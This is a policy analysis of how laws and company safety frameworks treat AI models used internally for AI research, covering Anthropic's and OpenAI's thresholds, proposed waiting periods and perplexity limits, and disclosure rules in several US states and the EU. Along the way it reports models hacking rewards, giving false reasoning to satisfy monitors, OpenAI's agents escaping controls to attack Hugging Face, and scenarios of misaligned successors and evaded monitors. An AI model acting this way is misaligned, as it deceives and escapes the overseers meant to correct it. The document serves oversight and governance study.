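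According to Infobae, the sources named two technical problems. The first is that more capable models get better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning, even if they have to bypass safety barriers. The second is that the most advanced systems reveal less of the step-by-step reasoning that researchers read to supervise them, and sometimes produce false reasoning that satisfies the people monitoring them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* reports that the systems were difficult or even impossible to control in some tests.

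These claims come from unnamed people, and outsiders can't test the models. The number of sources makes it unlikely that only a few isolated employees are worried, but it doesn't show how common the worry is across two large companies. Mathematical results offer some independent support for the claim about ability, since mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that helped write it. These results don't help anyone check the claim that the models hide their reasoning.

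Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes another possibility, in which the public could use the advanced systems only through particular business, scientific and mathematical applications. A developer could leave AI research off the list of applications, and would then not need a hidden limit like the one Anthropic first built into Fable 5.

Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson said the company's responsibility begins in training, and cited delays to the pretraining of a recent model while Anthropic strengthened its security. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements might slow its releases. Several employees of frontier companies feared that executives would put profit first. When Infobae wrote about the report, neither company had announced that it would stop releasing models.

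An internal-only policy would protect the public from customers who misuse a model. It would protect much less against theft, or against a model that acts against its developer's intentions, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. The company could also still use the model for research, so the policy would add to its lead even if it adopted the policy purely for safety.

The two motives would lead to different actions only if the company also restricted its own researchers. If it judged a model too deceptive for customers, it would also have a safety reason to keep the model away from the code used to train its successor, at least until researchers could supervise it reliably. That restriction would slow research at a company that relied on the model. Outsiders would have almost no way to see it, because customers would lose access to the model in either case.

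## How safety frameworks and proposed limits treat AI research

A company can use an unreleased model to build the next one, so a rule on release does little to restrain research use. Rules can also apply earlier, to training or internal use. For Mythos Preview, a rule on internal use would have applied 42 days before a rule on release.

Most of the law so far applies when a model is released. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a risk assessment before they release a new frontier model, and New York's RAISE Act will require the same from the start of 2027, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post from the AI Futures Project. The companies' own safety frameworks apply earlier, as would two proposals from November 2026, one by Dario Amodei and the other by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

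| Rule or proposal | When it applies |
|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Mainly before release |
| US interventions of June 2026 | At and after release |
| OpenAI's framework, High level | Before release, with security controls during development |
| OpenAI's framework, Critical level | During development |
| Anthropic's framework | During internal use and after release, with delays only under certain conditions |
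| Amodei's waiting period | After training, before research use |
| Pachocki's common limit | During training |

### Thresholds for automated research

A safety framework is a developer's own policy on which abilities would make a model dangerous and what precautions the developer would then take. Six of the twelve frameworks covered by METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) include AI research among those abilities, though Meta's and xAI's do not.

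Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, describes two ways to reach its threshold. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, to twice the pace Anthropic expected and twice the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Automated research must also plausibly have caused much of the doubling, and the trend must be likely to lead to further acceleration.

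Doubling the pace of progress means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency, which together are equivalent to nine times the compute. A year at twice the pace would be equivalent to 81 times the compute. Making researchers twice as productive might not double the pace, because doubling an input does not necessarily double progress.

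Anthropic revised the threshold in July to settle another case. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its usual pace because the easy ideas had run out, but AI brought it back to normal. Research would be twice as fast as it would otherwise have been, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed because the overall pace would have stayed steady. This makes sense if the purpose is to detect runaway self-improvement, but it also means that a company could get half its progress from AI without reaching the threshold.

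Anthropic (2026) judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an earlier version of the threshold, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. In June it still found no sustained, dramatic acceleration that it could attribute to AI. METR's November finding of two years of progress in one year is, at face value, the doubling the policy describes. Anthropic would still have to judge how much of it came from automated research and whether it would lead to more.

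Crossing the threshold would not automatically pause development. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that in the first version of the policy, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate precautions in place. Its plans under the current version include logging all critical development work and having AI search the logs for problems. It promises to delay development only if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its closest rivals have good safeguards and its own fall short of theirs. In the first case, the promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The top place in public rankings changes hands about every seven weeks, so Anthropic might seldom have such a lead.

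Anthropic's reason is that pausing alone would leave the least careful developers in front. It can still choose to pause, and its published risk reports cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. At a minimum, these include any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. By Anthropic's own index, none of its research was fully autonomous in August, so that minimum would not yet have applied to any model.

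OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks AI self-improvement alongside hacking and biological and chemical weapons, with a High and a Critical level for each. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must reduce the risks before release and secure the model during development. If it reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". The Critical level is therefore better suited to research use, because a model can be used for research without being released.

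In OpenAI's framework, one sign of Critical self-improvement is that models advance by a generation in a fifth of the usual time for several months. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that this comes too late, because seven months at that pace would bring nearly three years of ordinary progress before OpenAI had to respond. The post also criticizes OpenAI for not defining a generation or "several months", and says that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no outside evaluators. It proposes that developers halt once models succeed half the time at tasks that take a person two months. That line is clearer, but checking whether a model had crossed it would require building and scoring a set of two-month tasks.

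OpenAI's framework covers internal research use below the Critical level through its hacking category. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, it probably requires safeguards against misalignment when a model rated High in hacking is deployed internally at large scale. OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 as High in that category, and Fortune (2026) reports that some experts doubted whether the company had properly put these safeguards in place. The trigger is sensible because a model that can hack is harder to contain, but it would miss a model that was excellent at research and poor at hacking.

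Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has separate "critical capability levels" for machine-learning research. These are the minimum abilities with which a model could cause severe harm if the company took no precautions. METR lists the framework among those with conditions for halting both release and development.

### The interventions of June 2026

The US government's most direct interventions so far concerned who could use a model. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that on June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the government banned it and Mythos 5 for anyone who was not a US citizen. The government cited national security, reportedly because Amazon had found a way around the safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not tell which users were citizens, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the ban on June 30, after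 Anthropic had built a better system for blocking attempts to get around the safeguards, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of trusted partners because the government had asked for a staggered release. But OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

Neither measure mentioned AI research. The limited preview restricted OpenAI's customers but not its staff, so it lengthened the release gap. The ban on Anthropic's models depended on nationality, so read literally, it would also have kept Anthropic's own foreign researchers from using them. *Beware delaying public deployment* says only that the ban may have delayed internal use, and that it did not delay development. If the ban did apply to foreign staff, it restricted research use by accident, and their American colleagues could have continued the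 same experiments.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI interrupted its work twice in the following months, after its agents attacked Hugging Face and bypassed other barriers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes the first interruption. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for customers, and held back its largest planned run for longer. The pause also affected research use. OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then let each kind of work resume once it met stricter rules. Many jobs involving Astra were still waiting when OpenAI published the post.

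OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the activity being monitored. Requiring the same of every developer would make research agents about a fifth more expensive to run. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI later replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through the new system, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

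OpenAI kept selling its existing models during both pauses. Customers could use GPT-5.6 during the August pause, and OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking and would need stronger safeguards. OpenAI released Astra that week. The second pause, from September 20 to October 1, covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, but existing products stayed on the market.

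A rule based on use would require a developer to interrupt research use without interrupting sales, which is evidently possible. But OpenAI chose the terms of both pauses and decided when to resume. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that the September pause came at "a real competitive cost". They also complain that they make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

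### The argument against delaying release alone

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a company should not delay a release unless it also slows development and internal use. The danger it describes begins when a company uses a model for AI research and that model builds a stronger successor. If the first model has harmful goals, or secretly serves a few people, it can pass on those goals or that loyalty. By the time the company considers releasing a successor strong enough to seize power, the decisive mistake has already been made. In the *AI 2027* scenario, Agent-4 automates research late in 2027 and builds a misaligned Agent-5, to which company and government leaders defer by December. A safety review before Agent-5's release would have come too late.

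The post gives several reasons why the company might fail to withhold such a model. The model might behave well in tests in order to pass them, or outmanoeuvre the people who wanted to hold it back. It would be so useful that rivalry with other companies or countries would create pressure to release it. Even if the company refused, the model might escape, or someone might steal it.

Delaying a release also does harm in the meantime by widening the gap between what insiders and everyone else can use. The public and governments would know less about what was coming, power would be more concentrated, and outside safety researchers would have weaker models. The post says that a release to selected partners is a poor substitute for a general release, and that Anthropic should probably have released Mythos Preview soon after training it.

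Supporters of release controls can point to dangers that come from customers. For example, each week that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview gave defenders time to fix some of the software flaws the model could exploit. The post concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but says that its effect over one to five years is unclear and that it is likely to be harmful in the long run, because society would be less prepared when stronger models arrived.

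Release also helps rivals with their own AI research, which the post calls plausibly the biggest drawback of its position. If a new model raised rivals' research speed-up from 1.2 times to 1.5 times, they would do a quarter more research each week, and they could also start distilling the model. That would speed up the process the post proposes slowing. The post suggests that limits on AI research like those Anthropic built into Fable 5 could reduce this effect.

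Release controls are also easy to check, because a release is public and a government can see whether a company has obeyed. The company has a reason to fix whatever the government objects to, because it loses revenue until it does. Anthropic had an improved safeguard ready within three weeks of losing its sales of Fable 5. A government would have less leverage to get a fault fixed in a model used only in house.

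The post's argument is therefore most convincing for models that can do most of the work of building their successors. Its author expects little catastrophic risk from models at Mythos Preview's level, whether or not they are on sale, and calls the conclusions tentative. In a footnote, the author goes further for models close to automating AI research, recommending that companies release them to the public before using them for research.

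### A waiting period before research use

Amodei's proposal would regulate research use directly, though its steps set no specific limit on that use. In his September essay, he suggested that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic governments work with industry to govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. In July 2026, he and Pachocki had both signed a statement in which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

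On November 30, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added an outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, and the government could block models it judged unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Companies would also have to meet safety standards before advancing to more capable models, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor. Amodei called the wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", as quoted in Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*.

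The comparison with a nuclear reactor's control rod is apt, because the wait would matter more as research got faster. Suppose a new model would make research 1.5 times as fast as it is without AI, and its predecessor makes it 1.3 times as fast. If researchers have to use the predecessor for another 90 days, they lose as much research as people could do in 18 days without AI. If the new model would make research 10 times as fast and its predecessor makes it 5 times as fast, they lose 450 days' worth. The wait also limits how often one model can help build the next. When each model needs the last one's help, a 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. A company could stagger its models so that one finished its wait every month, but each would still depend on help from a model that was at least 60 or 90 days old.

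A wait of this length could also reverse the usual order in which people get a model. If the wait for Mythos Preview had begun on February 24, Anthropic's researchers could not have used the model to improve future ones until late April or late May, after partners got it on April 7. The footnote in *Beware delaying public deployment* recommends something close to this. But a rival that bought access could then use the model for its own research before its developer could, unless the law applied the wait to customers too.

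The law would also have to define the work it forbids, even though some engineering serves both products and research. An outside evaluator with good access could check how a company classified its work, but would have to read a large number of its tasks.

Anthropic plans to try a much shorter wait of 14 days on its own models, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). At speed-ups of 1.5 and 1.3, the wait would set it back by less than three days' worth of research. Anthropic has accepted a larger loss by postponing the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei wrote that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls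 for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). More than 100 staff are moving to safety work, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026).

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile blog post, reports that the 14-day wait exempts safety research and that Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse. If that is right, Anthropic's researchers could use a new model after two weeks while the public waited indefinitely, the gap the AI Futures Project warns about. A voluntary wait puts a company at a greater disadvantage when its rivals don't follow, and the post notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18.

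The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam argues that under the proposal, established companies would write the rules to keep others out and nobody would watch the regulator. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, thinks slower development is not enough and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei rejects a ban or a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build such systems first.

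### A common limit on capability

Pachocki's proposal ignores how a company uses its models. In a post for OpenAI on November 22, he suggested that developers agree on limits to how capable a model may become, measured mainly by perplexity. Perplexity describes how well a base model predicts text. Models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step in a passage it has not seen before, the model gives a probability, p, to the token that actually comes next. For a passage of N tokens:

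log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, its log-perplexity is about 0.92, using natural logarithms. Its perplexity is e^0.92, or about 2.5, so it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among two or three equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, and a model that was always certain and right would have a log-perplexity of zero.

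Pachocki published scores for OpenAI's models on the company's own code. The third column below converts each score into the geometric average of the probabilities that the model gave to the right tokens, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token | Abilities Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
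| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | above 45% | Major advances in hacking and mathematics |
| The model behind OpenAI's mathematical results | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking answers to open problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

Small improvements in the score have accompanied large changes in ability, and Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more surprises between 0.68 and 0.70, along with models that are harder to monitor and better at noticing when someone is testing them. He therefore wants developers to set a first limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone, such as developing a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

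The limit would apply to a base model before anyone decided whether it would serve customers or write training code. It would apply equally whether people or AI had found the improvements that went into the model. Pachocki thinks people pay too much attention to how much of the research process AI has taken over. He thinks AI might bring a sudden jump as early as 2027 by contributing to just one part of that process, the search for better pretraining methods.

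OpenAI's scores improved steeply in 2026, and Pachocki attributes most of the improvement to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation. Applying Anthropic's threshold requires estimating how much of an acceleration automation caused. A perplexity limit doesn't require this estimate, because a model at 0.69 breaches the limit regardless of what caused the improvement.

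Pachocki concedes that token-prediction scores have several weaknesses. Developers train and test on different text, so their scores are hard to compare. Predicting tokens is not a task anyone cares about in itself. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and near that limit, a tiny improvement could mean a large jump in ability. The score also misses most progress made after pretraining, including the step-by-step reasoning that made models much more capable.

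The last weakness is the most serious for a limit on AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop just beyond GPT-4's score, the limit would have allowed nearly all the progress of those years. A developer that reached a limit today could assign its AI researchers to post-training and keep improving its models. Pachocki proposes using other measurements alongside perplexity but doesn't specify which.

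Scores are hard to compare partly because developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. If the first scores 0.76, the second scores 0.95, which is worse than GPT-4's score, because the same total uncertainty is spread over fewer tokens. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests measuring uncertainty per byte of text to remove this effect. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base on the same code, divided into tokens the same way, and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

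Microsoft's result shows that rivals can use the same test, but because the code is private, outsiders can't verify either company's score. A binding limit would also give developers a reason to pick text on which their models did badly. Altman and Brockman adopted the idea soon after and proposed that companies be required to show they can monitor a model before crossing the first threshold. OpenAI did not specify who would enforce this or what role governments would play. Mowshowitz has called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own scores, though he notes that securities law may make this difficult for Anthropic before December 14, when the quiet period after its share sale ends.

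## What developers must or should disclose about research use

OpenAI published its perplexity scores voluntarily. Three American states and the European Union now require developers to report some information about the models they use in house, mostly to government agencies rather than the public. The state laws cover the risk of a catastrophe, not how much a model speeds up research, so even all the reports together may not show how fast a company's research is going.

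### What the laws require

California's SB 53 came first and took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law, which applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers that took in more than $500 million in the previous year must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use.

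These developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Only officials who need the summaries may see them, and the public can't get them through a records request. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments to the bill replaced public disclosure of these assessments with the confidential summaries.

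The public learns about a particular model when its developer releases it. The developer must then publish a report that includes the release date, the intended uses and, for large developers, a summary of the risk assessments. The law doesn't require the date staff began using the model, so a company can comply without revealing how long it used the model internally before release.

The definition of catastrophic risk limits what the state learns about research. It covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or another serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A company whose model doubled the pace of research would not have to mention this in its summary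 if it saw no material risk of such an incident.

The revenue threshold leaves a larger gap, because a well-funded laboratory that sold nothing and used its model only for research would not have to send the quarterly summaries, however capable the model was. California legislators wanted to spare small companies, but they used revenue, which measures commercial strength. Anyone who thinks research capability is the decisive asset would want the law to cover such a laboratory.

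New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will send their summaries to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (IRMI, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*). Large developers will also need a current disclosure statement on file before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*), so New York will know which companies to watch before they release anything.

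In July 2026, Illinois added a requirement, through SB 315, that large developers hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers send their summaries on internal use to the state's emergency management agency, as Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) explains. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For comparison, Anthropic took in $3 million about every 24 minutes over the summer of 2026.

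The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. The AI Act sets out the duties, and a Code of Practice explains how developers that sign it can fulfil them. Unlike the state laws, the Code directly mentions research use. As Maheshwari and colleagues point out, it lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of risk that developers must assess. It also requires them to tell the European AI Office how a model has been used, including to develop other models.

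A developer must give the AI Office this detailed report only when it places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, conclude that for a model that stays in house, the AI Office mainly receives the company's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents. The Act may apply more broadly, because it also covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use". It exempts systems built solely for scientific research, and although nobody has tested the limits of either provision, Kwon and Casper argue that developing the next commercial model doesn't qualify for the exemption.

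| Law | When a report covering internal use is due | Who receives it | What the public sees | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | The framework, and a report on each model at release | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The framework, and a report on each model at release | January 1, 2027 |
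| Illinois, SB 315 | Periodically | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | The framework, a report on each model at release, and some audit results | Mostly January 1, 2027; framework and audits later |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | When the model goes on the market | European AI Office | The reports on internal use are private | August 2, 2025 |

The Illinois entries also draw on BillTrack50's summary of the bill and on the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), which describes the two starting dates.

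All four sets of rules also require developers to report serious incidents, whether or not the model is on sale. Developers have 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois, and between 2 and 15 days under the European Code. Under California's law, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a rival stole a company's best research model and nobody was hurt, the company would not have to report the theft under this law. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, as far as is known, so it would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

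### How internal models escape these rules

Kwon and Casper compared the American and European rules in January 2026, before Illinois passed its law. They trace the rules' weaknesses to the regulation of ordinary products, which a company develops and then sells, with the danger beginning at the sale. That sequence doesn't fit a model that its developer uses to help build its successor.

The law is often unclear about when internal use triggers a developer's obligations. California and New York both expect developers to review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" in house, but neither defines the word. It could refer to how many people use the model, how long they use it or how heavily they rely on it. A company that lets a few researchers run thousands of agents could argue that its use isn't extensive because so few people have access.

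Internal models also change between reports. Kwon and Casper describe a system that its developer assesses in January and then adjusts daily through February, with more training, new tools and new connections to other systems. If the developer judges each change too small to report, nobody outside learns of the combined effect until the next quarterly summary. A research team might welcome such frequent changes, which customers would complain about in a commercial product.

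The hardest problem is that regulators can't ask about a model they don't know exists. A US Senate bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights from developers. But its main penalty is a ban on deployment, which it defines as giving a model to someone outside the company. Kwon and Casper note that a company could run a powerful model internally for years in breach of the bill, and the government might never find out unless an employee reported it.

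Even when officials receive a summary, the developer doesn't have to include the evaluation data behind it. Illinois' auditors should help with this once they start work in 2028, but they will be checking whether developers comply with their own plans, and Maheshwari and colleagues observe that the California and New York laws set no minimum standard for those plans. If Illinois follows that model, an auditor could confirm that a company was following a weak plan.

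Kwon and Casper suggest applying the duties according to what a system does, for example whether the company relies on it for important work or lets it reach sensitive infrastructure. This would fit research use well, but regulators would depend on the company to describe the work. Requiring a company to report once the total compute it uses to run a model passes a set limit would be easier to verify, but this rule would cover a model that drafts many harmless emails and miss one that makes a single important change to a training run.

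### When a new internal model needs a report

Maheshwari and colleagues wrote their guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy because the laws let developers decide most of what goes into a report. They want developers to make a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in house.

The scheme covers any system that poses a higher risk than anything the developer has released. Such a system might be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or have been trained in a new way that makes hidden flaws harder to rule out. If the developer has no valid safety case for the system, it should give the regulator a full safety case within 14 days. If only part of an existing case has failed, the developer can update that part within the same period. Quarterly reports cover small changes that add up.

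The safety case has to cover both the model and the company's own employees as possible sources of harm. For each, the developer assesses means, motive and opportunity. A weak model lacks the means to sabotage a training run, but Maheshwari and colleagues expect this reassurance to weaken as models improve. Monitoring and access limits reduce the opportunity, though they can fail. Over time, the developer will depend more on evidence that the model has no motive to do harm. Motive is the hardest of the three to measure because a model may behave well only during tests.

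A disclosure scheme that compares internal systems with released ones may miss some research use. Suppose a company releases a model and its staff keep using the same version, with the same safeguards, to write training code. The model is no more capable than the public one, so the scheme may not cover it, even if the company has a thousand times as many copies working on the next model. Maheshwari and colleagues include released models with expanded access in their definition of internal use, but their examples of higher-risk systems don't mention access.

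*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes disclosures for any model that a developer uses for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, running evaluations and maintaining the systems on which models are built, whether or not customers can use the model too. Basing disclosure on use is the better approach for anyone who thinks the use matters more than the model.

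### Four kinds of information

Charnock and colleagues sort what developers should disclose into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, and weigh the benefits and risks of each.

On capabilities, Charnock and colleagues would have developers explain how their internal models relate to the ones they sell. If an internal model is a variant of a public one, outsiders can infer what safety training it probably had and trace flaws from one generation to the next. Rivals could also use this information to learn about a new pretraining run long before the resulting model is released, so Charnock and colleagues would have developers give it to auditors and regulators first and publish it after a short delay.

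They also want scores on a few public tests of research and programming ability, which would reveal sudden jumps. Such tests are expensive to run properly, and the best models score near the maximum on some of them. A broad description of where internal models outperform public ones, such as in hacking, would cost less and perhaps be more useful, but it would also show thieves what they could gain by stealing the models. The most sensitive item is the share of internal computing that goes to models doing privileged work. A rise in that share would suggest that the company was automating more of its research, and might lead competitors to do the same.

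The items on usage relate most closely to research speed. Charnock and colleagues ask which tasks the models perform, how long they run without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. An outsider who knew that agents ran for days and wrote training data could judge how far an error might spread before anyone noticed. By answering, the developer might give away a use that rivals had not thought of, or attract scrutiny by admitting how little supervision the agents get.

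A developer that publishes the proportion of changes people review would also need to publish the total number of changes. If agents increase the volume of changes eightfold and people still review 90 percent, eight times as many changes go through unreviewed, but the published proportion stays the same. The developer would also have to say what a review involves, because an expert can approve a change after an hour's work or after a glance.

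Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose the safeguards on their internal models, how they have tried to break those safeguards, and the models' scores on tests for misaligned behaviour and for how easily people can monitor their reasoning. Outside scrutiny can reveal flaws in these safeguards. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. But a detailed public account of the same system would help an attacker or a misaligned model evade it. Charnock and colleagues think developers can safely publish their general methods for training a model to behave well, but should share the design of particular monitors only with trusted reviewers.

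Their items on governance are about people and rules:

- **Prohibited uses.** A list would reveal whether the company had considered dangers such as a model changing its own weights. It could also expose an obvious omission.
- **Rules for employees.** Outsiders could check that staff have a way to report problems. A company without one would look bad.
- **Monitored behaviours and planned responses.** These would show whether the company was prepared for trouble, but too much detail could help a model or an employee evade detection.
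- **Reviews of the rules.** Regular reviews matter because internal systems change so often. If companies must publish the results, they may avoid looking too closely.
- **Access.** The number and seniority of the people with access would help outsiders judge how concentrated control is. Names or detailed permissions would help someone trying to recruit an insider.

A company could also use any of this information to defend poor practice by pointing to a competitor whose practice is worse. Charnock and colleagues call this a "marginal risk argument", but they still expect the benefits of disclosure to outweigh the drawbacks.

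They recognise that companies may not agree to everything, so they pick four items to start with: monitored behaviours and responses, differences in ability from public models, safety mitigations, and human review of changes to the training pipeline. The list is sensible for preventing accidents but less useful for finding out whether research is accelerating, because it leaves out the compute share and how long agents work alone. Only the item on human review deals directly with how the next model is built.

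### Measuring research automation

Maheshwari and colleagues propose measures that would help with the question of speed, several of them from the 2026 paper *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. One is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. A 60 percent fall means a 2.5-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, and a 90 percent fall means a tenfold gain. If developers published this figure along with the growth of their research effort, economists could estimate the returns to research with much less guesswork.

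Another measure is the ratio of what a company spends on running models for research to what it pays its researchers. A steep rise in this ratio would be hard to hide and would suggest that agents were taking over a good deal of work. But the ratio depends on whether a company counts its agents' work at list price or at cost, so companies would have to agree on one method before anyone could compare their ratios.

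Maheshwari and colleagues also include a measure that Toner and colleagues had asked for, the split of compute between experiments designed by people and those designed by AI. It is a closer measure of research judgement than lines of code. But if a researcher suggests an idea, lets a model turn it into twenty experiments and then picks five, two honest companies could classify those five differently.

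Controlled comparisons would give better evidence of a speed-up. A developer could give matched research tasks to people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. It could supplement these comparisons with staff surveys, provided it published the questions and explained how it chose the respondents. Maheshwari and colleagues also suggest recording how long people take over each question, since a very quick estimate of a year's productivity probably involved little thought.

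The release gap that Toner and colleagues want to track would be far easier to disclose, because it requires only the dates when staff first used a model and when it was released. Once the model is on sale, a rival could probably do little with the first date. Anthropic has already published that first date for Mythos Preview. The company's automation index is more ambitious, but outsiders can't check the internal records behind it.

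### What disclosure costs and how to reduce the cost

Disclosure can help rivals even if it contains no code. A report that agents had successfully taken over some stage of training might encourage rivals to try the same, as the release of o1 encouraged them to build reasoning models. The risk is greatest when a developer discloses a new method, and small when it discloses a figure such as the number of employees with access.

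Publishing signs of acceleration could also encourage developers to race. If one company revealed that it had moved half of its research compute to AI agents, its competitors might feel they had to do the same. But developers already race against leads they can't see, so secrecy doesn't prevent a race. Charnock and colleagues consider the risk of racing small compared with the benefits of oversight, though no one has good evidence on how companies would react.

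Theft is a more concrete concern. Maheshwari and colleagues think an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. But if a company announced that it had a much stronger model in house, a thief would learn when to try, and he might learn how from a description of its access controls. They would put information about insider threats in a confidential annex for regulators. They also warn developers that a misbehaving AI system might read what they publish.

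Confidential reporting deals with many of these worries, and banks, drug companies and nuclear operators already share secrets with regulators. But it creates a new target, since one state office could end up holding summaries from every frontier developer. It also removes public pressure, so the few officials who see the summaries need the technical skill to recognise poor safeguards and the authority to act on them. California's law gives the Office of Emergency Services the summaries, but the sections on reporting don't give it the power to stop a company from using a model.

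Delaying disclosure protects information that soon goes out of date, such as the timing of a training run. Researchers following a trend over several years would lose little if every figure appeared 90 days late. But a report with that delay would have been useless as a warning about Mythos Preview. If the 90 days had started at the model's first internal use, the report would have come out on May 25, almost seven weeks after partners got the model. As research speeds up, more happens during a delay of the same length.

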